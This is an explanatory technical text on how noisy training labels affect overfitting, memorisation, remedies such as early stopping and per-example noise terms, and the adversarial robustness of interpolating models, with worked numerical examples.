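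Proofs of benign overfitting in networks typically require far more dimensions than examples. Karhadkar and colleagues cite one for two-layer networks that requires at least about n² log n dimensions for n examples. For 500 examples, ignoring constants, that is 1.6 million input values, about 29 times as many as a EuroSAT picture has. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that the office's classifier would overfit harmfully.

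Tempered behaviour may not depend on gradient descent. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) analyse a network picked at random from all networks of a given width W and depth that fit the training data. If a smaller network can represent the true relation and a fraction ε of labels is corrupted, the error is at most Wε, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Even without those factors, the bound reaches 100% at a width of 100 with 1% of labels corrupted, so it guarantees little for wide networks.

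### The final ascent

With enough label noise, a network's test loss can rise again at large widths, although double descent suggests that widening a network beyond the interpolation threshold improves it. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) call this rise the final ascent in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. They found it with two-layer networks on MNIST, and with ResNet-34 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

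Label noise can make the loss rise again at large widths, and the noise level at which this final ascent appears depends on the amount of data. With 60% of labels flipped, Xue and colleagues saw it when they trained on 3,000 digits or 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, one twentieth of each training set, but not on 30,000 digits or 10,000 photographs. In some settings 20% noise was enough. Errors that follow a pattern, with certain classes mistaken for certain others, had a stronger effect than evenly spread errors. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, 30% patterned errors produced a final ascent, while 40% evenly spread errors did not.

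To explain it, they split the expected squared error of a simplified network into three parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}_{\text{clean}}+\text{variance}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction over many repetitions of training, and variance measures how much individual predictions scatter around that average. The network is linear and has a fixed random first layer. As it gets wider, the bias falls, and the variance that would exist without label noise rises and then falls. The variance due to label noise rises steadily, at least when there are many more examples than input dimensions. In that case their formula implies that it approaches

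$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

for very wide networks, where σ² is the variance of the label errors, d the number of input dimensions and n the number of examples. A tenth of the data means ten times the noise variance, which is why the final ascent matters more when data are limited.

Stronger weight decay makes the final ascent more pronounced because it reduces the effect of label noise much more in narrow networks than in wide ones. In their formula, with a weak penalty (0.05 in their units), label noise adds 0.71κ to the error when the width equals the input dimension and 0.99κ at ten times that width. With a strong penalty (0.8), it adds 0.25κ and 0.85κ.

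The explanation also has a limit, because the ascent in the linear model comes from holding the penalty fixed. A fixed penalty has less effect in a wider network of this type, since the fit is spread over more weights. With a penalty raised in proportion to the width and tuned, the widest network would do at least as well as any narrower one. Xue and colleagues also held the penalty fixed in their network experiments, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain with tuning.

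Fewer examples don't always make things worse, either. In simulations of the linear model with one fifth as many examples as input dimensions, the noise variance rose with width and then fell, which rules out a final ascent. The office has about one hundredth as many pictures as input values, although neighbouring pixels are so similar that the effective number of dimensions is much smaller. Comparing several widths is safer than assuming that the largest is best. Xue and colleagues also got lower test loss from wide networks by removing a random share of the weights before training.

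### What memorising networks have in common

To test the extreme case where all labels are arbitrary, Attri and Guth assigned random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and trained 20 networks on them from different starting weights. The trained networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On test photographs, each became more confident as training went on, but they disagreed more and more, and their accuracy stayed near chance. For a given test photograph, the predicted class was evenly distributed over the ten classes as the starting weights varied. If the networks had memorised labels the way one-nearest-neighbour does, with a shared measure of similarity, they would have given the same wrong labels to the same test photographs. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on new photographs.

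The training data therefore determined what the networks memorised, but not how memorising it changed their answers on other inputs. This suggests that averaging several copies could cancel some of the damage from wrong labels. The experiment doesn't show that this would work for ordinary noisy datasets, in which most labels are right and the networks also learn a shared pattern.

When only some labels are random, a network's inner layers can retain useful structure even after its held-out accuracy has fallen sharply. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tested for this structure with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations of one inner layer as input. One of their probes finds the main directions in which the activations of each class's training images vary, then assigns a new image to the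 class whose directions it matches best. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network. In most of their experiments, with 20% to 80% of labels replaced at random, the probe on at least one layer was more accurate than the network at the end of training. The network and probe usually improved together at first, but after the peak the probe lost much less accuracy.

Replacing the network's last layer with a simpler probe, which has one direction per class, raised test accuracy in many cases without further training, so the memorising networks still contained information that their final weights used badly. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, which often got worse after the edit. Some of its early layers also supported very accurate probes before any training, so the probe's success in those layers can't come from anything the network learned. Part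 of it probably comes from the probe itself, which summarises each class as a whole without trying to fit every label. Logistic regression, which does try to fit the labels, usually did worse on the same layers.

### Stopping early

Early stopping saves the network as it was just before it started to fit wrong labels. It needs no extra training, but it does need a way to find the peak in accuracy. A held-out set with noisy labels can be used for this if the errors are random. If 20% of labels in a ten-class problem are flipped evenly to other classes, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers measured accuracy from 72.2% to 64.4%. For small datasets, the size of the held-out set is a bigger problem than its noisy labels. With only 100 held-out pictures, sampling error can hide a modest peak.

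Early stopping also depends on the mislabelled examples having little in common. If the 100 mislabelled pictures in the linear example were all hazy forests, haze would be a shared feature, and the model would learn the error only several times more slowly than the class feature, instead of hundreds of times more slowly. No stopping time would then separate the two cleanly. Early stopping can also leave rare but valid examples unlearned, because few other examples share their features.

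### A noise term for every example

Another remedy lets training continue but gives the wrong labels somewhere else to go. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, add a separate noise term to the network's output for each training example. Their method, sparse over-parameterization, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta)+u_i\odot u_i-v_i\odot v_i,\;y_i\big),$$

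where N is the number of examples, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for example i, and ℓ compares the corrected output with the recorded label yᵢ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have one entry per class, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a lake picture carries the label "river", the noise term can add 1 to "river" and subtract 1 from "lake", so the network can go on answering "lake". New inputs get no noise term. For the office's 500 pictures and ten classes, the method adds 10,000 parameters.

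The starting values of these extra parameters determine how much they absorb. All entries of uᵢ and vᵢ start near 10⁻⁸, and in the simplified version of the method, each step changes them in proportion to their current size and the remaining error. The noise term therefore grows exponentially if the error persists, but if the network soon fits the label through a shared pattern, the error disappears before the term has grown. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) accordingly describes the method as using the network's early, still robust state to estimate the noise.

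Liu and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives ResNet-34's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | CIFAR-10, plain training | CIFAR-10, noise terms | CIFAR-100, plain training | CIFAR-100, noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.32 | 93.18 | 51.43 | 74.67 |
| 40% | 82.65 | 90.09 | 45.23 | 70.12 |
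| 60% | 76.15 | 86.76 | 36.31 | 60.26 |
| 80% | 59.28 | 68.32 | 20.23 | 30.20 |

Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 25 on CIFAR-100, while training time rose from 0.9 to 1.0 hours. With 60% of labels flipped, one-nearest-neighbour would get about 40% accuracy. The baseline on CIFAR-10 did much better than that, so its networks probably did not repeat wrong labels on held-out images as often as those labels appeared in training. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, an earlier method that adds a penalty against learning wrong labels did better, with 73.86% accuracy.

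Human errors are a harder test because they are less random. On CIFAR-10 images with the worst of three human labels, an extended version of the method reached 93.24% accuracy, compared with 77.69% for plain training. The extended version also used a different network and two more kinds of regularization, so the noise terms account for only part of that gain. On a million clothing images with labels derived from the text of shopping websites, the basic method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.5%.

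The method assumes that noise is sparse, meaning that most labels are right, as *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) also points out. Liu and colleagues prove for a linear model that it separates noise from signal exactly if

$$k^2 r<\frac{N}{4\mu},$$

where k is the number of wrong labels, r the number of independent patterns in the data, and μ a measure of how much any single example stands out, which is at least 1. With 500 examples, one pattern and μ = 1, the theorem covers at most 11 wrong labels, or 2.2%. With ten patterns it covers 3. The experiments succeeded far outside these limits, but all of them used tens of thousands of pictures or more, so neither the proof nor the measurements show how well the method works on 500 pictures with 20% noise.

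The value of μ matters most for unusual examples. If one example, such as the only salt lake in the set, has a pattern that no other example shares, μ takes its largest possible value, N/r, and the theorem no longer covers even one wrong label. A model can fit such an example equally well by learning a rare pattern or by treating its label as noise, and the data don't determine which is right.

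## How fitting noisy labels makes predictions fragile near training points

A model can fit noisy labels exactly without losing held-out accuracy. Suppose we have 80 noisy measurements of a quantity that depends on a single input x, and a smooth curve through the middle of them predicts new cases well. If we change the curve only at the 80 training inputs, so that it equals the measured value at each one, the new curve interpolates the data. Its standard risk is the same as the smooth curve's, because a new input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on one of the 80 points.

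A model that fits noisy labels exactly has a much higher adversarial risk than standard risk. An adversary who can shift inputs by up to r can move a test input onto any training input within r, where the prediction contains the full measurement error. If several training inputs are within r, the adversary can pick the one with the largest error. With 80 training inputs drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 4 and r = 0.05, a test input has two training inputs within r on average, and about 87% of test inputs have at least one.

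### What a tight fit costs

Peng and Yang turn this argument into a theorem in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They consider d inputs that each range from 0 to 1 and are spread fairly evenly, and labels that equal an unknown true function plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². A model f interpolates to within δ if

$$\max_{1\le i\le n}|f(X_i)-Y_i|\le\delta,$$

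where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the input and label of the i-th of n training examples. Here δ measures how closely the model fits the labels, and r replaces ε as the limit on perturbations. An exact fit has δ = 0.

Their adversarial risk uses the squared difference between the prediction at the perturbed input and the true value at the original one. Peng and Yang work out how low the best interpolating method can keep this risk when the true function is the least favourable one with a given smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has). If δ is at most a fixed multiple of σ and nrᵈ is small, the answer is, up to constant factors,

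$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+nr^d.$$

The first term arises because the true function changes between the original and perturbed inputs. The second is the ordinary error from estimating a function with n noisy examples. These two terms apply to all methods, while the third applies only to methods that interpolate. The region within r of a test input has a volume proportional to rᵈ, so the expected number of training points in it is on the order of nrᵈ. When this number is far below 1, it is roughly the probability that the adversary can reach a training point, and reaching one adds a squared error of about σ².

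Peng and Yang prove that no interpolating method can avoid the third term by considering a true function that is zero everywhere, so that every label is pure noise. An interpolating model's prediction at a training input can differ from the label by at most δ, so its error there is at least the size of the noise minus δ. The adversary moves to the training input within reach where the error is largest. They show that the bound is achievable by altering a good smooth estimate at the training points, as in the example of the 80 measurements.

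With 500 examples, two input variables and β = 1, and with constants ignored, perturbations start to matter more than ordinary estimation error when r reaches about 0.21 for methods that don't interpolate and about 0.009 for methods that do. Once nrᵈ reaches about 1, the risk of interpolating methods no longer shrinks as the data grow. When nrᵈ exceeds a certain multiple of log n, their risk grows like log(nrᵈ), and a model that always predicts zero eventually does better.

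Looser fits avoid this damage. If δ exceeds a certain multiple of √(log n), the third term no longer matters. The largest of n Gaussian errors also grows like √(log n), and for 500 examples it is typically a little over three standard deviations, so a fit this loose hardly has to follow the noise. But if δ grows more slowly than √(log n), the damage is severe for any r of at least about n^(−1/d).

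Replacing the jumps in the altered curve with continuous or even differentiable bumps gives the same rate if the bumps are narrow enough, so requiring a smooth model doesn't remove the third term. A better network architecture doesn't remove it either, because the theorem covers every method that fits the labels this tightly. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and describes the worst-case true function, so an interpolating model may do better on a particular problem.

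### The effect in simulated data

Peng and Yang checked the theory on simulated datasets of 80 examples. In their first case, the true function was x³ − x for x between −2 and 2, and the noise had a variance of 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions, measured against the true function.

| Method | No perturbation | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
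| Same fit, forced to within about 0.9 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same fit, forced to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training points, so their errors on unperturbed inputs are identical. Under attack, the tightest of the three has about three times the error of the smooth fit. The singular kernel fits the training labels exactly because it averages nearby labels with weights that grow without limit as the input approaches a training point. Other theorists had proved that this method learns at the best possible rate under standard risk. Its error is low without perturbation but nearly nine times as high at r = 0.05.

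Part of every increase comes from the true function, which is steep near the ends of the range. Even a predictor that matched this function exactly would have an average squared error of about 0.05 after a shift of 0.05. The noise would produce roughly the rest of the singular kernel's increase, because an average of two training points are within reach and the largest squared noise value among them is expected to be about 0.7.

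One-nearest-neighbour does badly even without an adversary because it copies the noise in the nearest training label at every point. Its error of 0.534 is close to the noise variance. The two-layer network's results varied so much between repetitions (standard errors of 0.822 and 2.155) that its ranking is unreliable.

### Why more data can make an exact fit worse

When the perturbation limit stays the same, adding noisy examples puts more of them within the adversary's reach. Peng and Yang call the result the curse of sample size. In their second simulated case, with r = 0.1, they increased the number of examples from 80 to 300. The smooth fit's error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the singular kernel's error rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

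A simple calculation gives almost the same numbers. The adversary can reach about four training points when there are 80 and about 15 when there are 300. The largest square among four noise values with variance 0.5 averages about 1.2, and among 15 it averages about 2.2. The growth is slow because large Gaussian errors are rare. In the theory, if r stays fixed at (n/log n)^(−1/d) while the dataset grows from n examples to n², the risk of the best interpolating method rises from the order of log log n to the order of log n.

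The curse applies to models that keep fitting every label. Methods that average out the noise, such as the smooth fit, can become more robust with additional data.

More input dimensions help because they leave more space between examples. The perturbation at which the risk of interpolating methods stops shrinking is of order n^(−1/d). For 500 examples, this is 0.002 with one input, 0.045 with two and 0.54 with ten, again ignoring constants. The surveying office's pictures have tens of thousands of input values, so an invisible change could not turn one picture into another unless the two were already nearly identical. This theorem therefore doesn't explain why a classifier of such pictures might be fragile.

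### A small network on real data

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. They used 100 random splits of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG dataset, each with 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. The network had three hidden layers and about 166,000 parameters, or roughly 550 per training car. Both inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and the adversary could change each by up to 0.1.

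Between pass 30 and pass 1,000 over the training data, the median standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the median adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The results at pass 1,000 are very uncertain (±0.253 for the standard error and ±1.213 for the adversarial error), so the direction of the change is better established than its size. Neither the true relation nor the noise in these labels is known, so some of the increase could come from the network becoming steeper for reasons other than fitting noise.

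Both kinds of error were lower with all predictors than with two, and the adversarial error rose less in proportion to the standard error. This fits the theory's prediction about dimensions, although the extra predictors also added useful information about fuel economy.

The experiment suggests that training should stop earlier if robustness is the goal. With two inputs, median standard error was lowest at pass 30, while median adversarial error was lowest at pass 20 for both perturbation sizes Peng and Yang tried. Across the 100 splits, the best stopping point for robustness also tended to come before the best one for standard error. Someone who stops training when standard error on held-out examples is lowest may therefore have lost some robustness. Finding the earlier point requires measuring error on perturbed held-out examples during training.

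### Wrong labels in classification

With two classes, label noise flips some of the training labels. An interpolating classifier reproduces those flipped labels, so an adversary can cause an error by moving a test point to a nearby mislabelled training example whose given label differs from the test point's true label. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that with enough data this makes every interpolating classifier fragile, whatever its architecture or training method.

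Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. Take any bounded region that contains a share c of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that cover it. If the number of examples n satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{8N}{cq}\log\frac{2N}{p},$$

then, with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier that fits all n labels has an adversarial risk of at least c/4.

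Paleka and Sanyal prove this by counting the balls that receive a wrong label. One of the two true classes makes up at least half of the data in the region, so they consider only that class. They cover it with N balls and discard any that hold less than 1/(2N) of the class. The discarded balls together hold less than half of the class, so the remaining balls cover at least half.

An example from this class has a probability of at least q/(2N) of falling into a given remaining ball and having a wrong label. With enough examples, every remaining ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball of radius r/2 are at most r apart, so the adversary can move every input in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where an interpolating classifier predicts the wrong label. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of 1/4.

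The number of balls, N, grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, r is 0.1, p is 5% and the adversary can change every input by up to r. If the data lie on a line from 0 to 1, then N = 10 and the theorem requires about 4,800 examples. On a square, N = 100 and it requires about 66,000, and in a cube it requires about 850,000. The theorem's constants are larger than necessary. On the line, 500 examples already put about ten wrong labels within 0.1 of a typical input.

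The theorem is more useful when the data form tight clusters. If 20% of the data lie in a cluster that one ball can cover, on the order of 1/q examples are enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%, no matter how widely the rest of the data are spread.

An earlier theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) guarantees a similar effect, but only if much of the data falls into balls that each contain a single class and a reasonable share of the data. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem does not require this condition. They doubt that real images meet it, because CIFAR-10 images from different classes are not much farther apart than images from the same class.

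### Fragility at ordinary sample sizes

For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and r = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would require at least 10^784 examples. Covering the space with cubes of side 0.2 would take 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548, which is also unattainable. Yet networks trained on noisy labels are fragile with a few thousand examples.

Sanyal and colleagues showed this with an artificial task. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. Then they trained a network with four fully connected layers and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness range.

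When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were so similar that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, it could tell examples apart and memorised them. Test error then rose with the share of flipped labels, and adversarial error rose more. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise while adversarial error increased considerably.

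Sanyal and colleagues also reduced the activations of the network's last hidden layer to two dimensions and found that most successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. After 20 training iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both. This supports early stopping as a defence and suggests that memorising the flipped labels caused much of the vulnerability.

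The adversary only had to make the network's internal activations similar to those for a mislabelled training picture. It could not turn one picture into the other, because two pictures with independent pixel noise of variance 1 differ by more than a quarter of the brightness range in about 86% of their pixels.

Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result on the full MNIST dataset. They assigned random labels to varying shares of the training digits and trained a network with four convolutional layers. Adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly.

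CIFAR-10 networks can fail at much smaller perturbations. In a later version of the study, a DenseNet-121 network trained with 10% of labels flipped reached an adversarial error of 80% when perturbations were limited to about 0.004. With 70% flipped, a limit of about 0.001 was enough. Paleka and Sanyal estimated these values from a graph and used them to test whether their theorem could explain the result. If it could, reducing the limit to a quarter would require about 4ᵏ times as many wrong labels, where k is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Seven times as many were enough, which gives k ≈ 1.4. Real photographs vary in far more than two dimensions, so something other than the density of wrong labels must contribute.

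Wrong labels are not the only source of fragility, and Sanyal and colleagues point out that removing them does not make a network robust. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its predictions into broader groups. They trained another on the same images, but labeled directly with the broader groups. The first network was more robust at every perturbation size they tried.

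### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

If memorising noisy labels makes networks fragile, networks trained to be robust should avoid memorising them. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained two networks on it. The network trained in the ordinary way fitted every label. The network trained adversarially, with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

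This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the experiment used all 60,000 training digits, about 9,000 had random labels, and some 900 of those would have been correct by chance. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted most of the wrong labels, even though almost everything it failed to fit was noise. Sanyal and colleagues also found genuine labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fitted all the errors they show, while adversarial training fitted none of them.

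Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual but correctly labelled examples, which is probably one reason it lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, training against perturbations of length 0.25 lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 97.23% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77%. At length 1.0, they fell to 86.03% and 81.62%.

### How the training method amplifies the damage

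Paleka and Sanyal show that the enormous sample size their theorem requires is not just a weakness of the proof. They consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with about 1.01ᵈ training examples and any rate of label noise. For perturbations of less than a quarter of the sphere's radius, some classifier fits every label and still has an adversarial risk that approaches zero as d grows. This classifier follows the true rule everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled points. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so hardly any test inputs are close enough for a perturbation to move them onto a mislabelled point.

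For d = 784, 1.01ᵈ is about 2,400 examples, and for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input values, it is about 2 × 10¹³. So fitting noisy labels does not force a classifier to be fragile when the data are evenly spread in such high dimensions. If networks are fragile anyway, the cause must be how real data cluster or inductive bias, which is the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at certain solutions among the many that fit the data exactly.

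Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the role of inductive bias with data that lie on a line in a plane. Suppose the line is 100 units long, the perturbation radius r is 0.1, and ten examples are mislabeled. A classifier that makes a pinpoint exception for each of them is vulnerable only within 0.1 of those points, or on 2% of the line.

Another classifier makes the same pinpoint exceptions on the line, but each widens into a broad region just above the line, like the head of a letter T. If every head extends 2 units to either side and none of them overlap, 40% of the line lies under a head. The adversary can push any input in that 40% slightly upwards and get the wrong class. Both classifiers have the same held-out accuracy, because unperturbed test inputs all lie on the line.

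Paleka and Sanyal tested whether networks behave this way by training one on only 50 points with three coordinates each. The first coordinate determined the class, the second varied moderately and the third hardly varied. They flipped 10% of the labels and used a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, giving the network about 100 parameters per example. It fitted all 50 labels, including the flipped ones.

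In the plane where the third coordinate is zero, the flipped labels made only small discs of radius 0.04 vulnerable. But the network assigned almost the entire plane to one class when the third coordinate was 0.04, and to the other class when it was −0.04. An adversary could therefore change the prediction for practically every point by moving the third coordinate by 0.04. Paleka and Sanyal put the adversarial risk at 100%. The pattern appeared in three runs with different random seeds, and networks trained on the unflipped labels did not show it to the same degree.

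A plausible reason is that the network used tiny differences in the third coordinate to separate mislabelled points from their neighbours. Amplifying these differences required large weights, which also amplify an adversary's changes. High-dimensional linear models have many directions like this third coordinate, and *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that their adversarial risk can become extremely large even when overfitting does little harm to held-out error.

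A second theoretical example, by Sanyal and colleagues, shows that the choice of model class can prevent this fragility. The inputs are numbers close to integers, and the true class depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest integer contain an odd number of ones. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit scattered wrong labels, and the rule that fits best has no standard or adversarial error. A learner that can assign a class to any collection of intervals can fit every label and still have no standard error, but its adversarial error is at least 10%.

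No one has yet proved that networks of practical size must be fragile after fitting noise in ordinary amounts of data. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that, for networks with a single hidden layer, the number of examples needed to guarantee fragility grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of neurons and the input dimension.

### Random flips and human mistakes

Most of these results assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But people mislabel unusual pictures more often. Paleka and Sanyal argue that these mistakes harm robustness less, because few other inputs lie near an unusual picture.

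Suppose that half of the data falls into 10 common types and the other half into 1,000 rare ones, and that a single mislabelled example makes its whole type vulnerable. If 50 of 500 training labels are flipped at random, about 25 flips land among the common types, or 2.5 per type. The flips hit about 92% of the common types and a small share of the rare ones, so an adversary can change the prediction for about 47% of new inputs. If all 50 flips land among the rare types instead, they affect at most 50 of the 1,000. A classifier that confines each error to its own type is then vulnerable on no more than 2.5% of new inputs.

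Paleka and Sanyal tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong. They trained ResNet-34 until it fitted all the labels, then repeated the training with the same share of random errors and with the original labels. Random errors led to higher adversarial risk than human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

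The human labelling errors in CIFAR-10 also tended to fall on pictures with high memorisation scores. The score measures how much worse a model does on a picture when that picture is left out of its training set, so a high score indicates that few other pictures resemble it. This agrees with the proposed explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, human annotators may confuse classes that look alike, and such errors may distort a network less than labelling a truck as a frog.

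Human labeling errors can still be harmful in other ways. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, for instance, patterned errors affected test loss in wide networks more than evenly spread errors did. An experiment with randomly flipped labels may therefore overstate how much human errors reduce robustness and understate how much they affect held-out performance.

Random label flips can do damage comparable to that of deliberately placed errors. Paleka and Sanyal compare random flips with an attacker who inserts mislabelled examples where they do the most damage. They prove that random flips cause at least half the attacker's adversarial risk if the perturbation limit for the random flips is twice as large and their training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. To make a large share of inputs vulnerable, an attacker must place wrong labels where data are dense, and random flips also tend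 to land there.

The proof's constants are large for small datasets. If inserting 50 examples in a set of 500 makes half of all inputs vulnerable, the proof requires about 14,000 examples, with 10% of labels flipped at random, to guarantee half that effect with 95% probability. With 500 examples, a few deliberately chosen errors could therefore do much more damage than the same number of random ones.

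## How noise spread over many input features escapes the test error

A label error can make a model fragile even when no training example lies near the test input. In a linear model with far more input features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator fits each label error by placing tiny weights on thousands of features. On a random new input, the effects of these weights nearly cancel, so held-out error stays low. An adversary can make the effects add up by shifting every feature slightly in the direction of its weight.

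### A worked example with two models

The numbers in this example are invented. The training set has 100 examples, each with one useful feature of variance 1 and 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001 each, so the irrelevant features have a total variance of 1. All features are independent and normally distributed around zero. The correct prediction is the value of the useful feature, so its true weight is 1. Each label also contains a random error with variance 0.25.

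Let xᵢ be the useful value of example i, yᵢ its label and zᵢ the vector of its irrelevant values. The squared length of zᵢ is about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, while the dot product of two different vectors, zᵢ·zⱼ, is typically about 0.01 in magnitude, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The interpolator's irrelevant weights are a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by some number aᵢ. On training example i they add about aᵢ to the output, so an exact fit requires aᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ, where w is the useful weight. The squared length of the irrelevant weights is about the sum of the aᵢ². Finding the smallest weights that fit the data therefore amounts to minimising

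$$w^2+\sum_{i=1}^{100}(y_i-wx_i)^2,$$

which gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}\approx\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99.$$

Label noise typically moves w by about 0.05 either way. Since w is close to 1, each aᵢ is close to the error in label i, so the squared length of the irrelevant weights is about 100 × 0.25 = 25.

The expected squared error on new examples is about 0.255. Noise in their labels contributes 0.25, the error in w contributes 0.0025, and the irrelevant weights contribute 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025. No predictor can do better than 0.250.

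Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared training errors plus a penalty times the sum of squared weights, so it doesn't have to fit the labels exactly. With a penalty of 9, the same calculation gives w ≈ 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and makes each aᵢ a tenth of yᵢ − wxᵢ. The squared length of the irrelevant weights falls to about 0.26. Test error is about 0.260, slightly higher than the interpolator's, because the penalty also shrinks the useful weight.

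An input change of length 0.2 can move a linear model's output by at most 0.2 times the length of its weight vector. For the interpolator, that maximum is 0.2 × √26 ≈ 1.02, about as much as the correct answer typically varies. The adversary reaches it by changing each irrelevant feature by about 0.002, a fifth of its standard deviation.

| Model | Useful weight | Squared length of irrelevant weights | Test error | Output change, worst input change | Output change, random input change |
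|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.99 | 25 | 0.255 | 1.02 | 0.010 |
| Ridge, penalty 4 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.255 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Ridge, penalty 9 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0.21 | 0.002 |

A test input is typically at least 1.4 away from every training input, seven times as far as this adversary can move it. So the previous section's argument about nearby training points can't explain the damage.

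Held-out error is a poor guide here. Someone choosing between the interpolator and ridge with penalty 9 on that basis would need more than a thousand held-out examples to detect the difference reliably, and would then pick the fragile model. Adding random noise to the test inputs wouldn't expose the problem either, since it moves the interpolator's output by only 0.01. (A single outlier in the training set also affects the two models differently, because the interpolator has to fit it exactly.)

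The difference remains if the models only have to predict the sign of the correct answer. On unperturbed inputs, the interpolator is right about 98% of the time, and ridge with penalty 9 is right more than 99% of the time. An adversary making changes of length 0.2 can flip the interpolator's answer on about 70% of inputs, compared with 18% for ridge and 16% for the true rule.

### When an exact fit costs little accuracy

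Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Let Tₖ be the total variance of all directions after the first k. Two measures describe these remaining directions:

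$$r_k=\frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

Both are effective ranks, which count directions but give less weight to those with little variance. If the m remaining directions all have the same variance, both equal m. If a few directions have most of the variance, both are small.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of the number of examples n. The first k* directions vary enough for the model to learn their weights from the data, and the others absorb the noise. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows.

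| Ratio | What a small value means | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| r₀/n | The total variance, in multiples of the largest λ, is small compared with n, so interpolation barely distorts the true weights | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| k*/n | There are few high-variance directions per example | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| n/R at k* | The remaining directions behave like far more than n equally strong ones | 100/10,000 = 0.01 |

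Up to constant factors, label noise with variance σ² adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

to the test error. In the worked example this is 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005, which matches the direct calculation.

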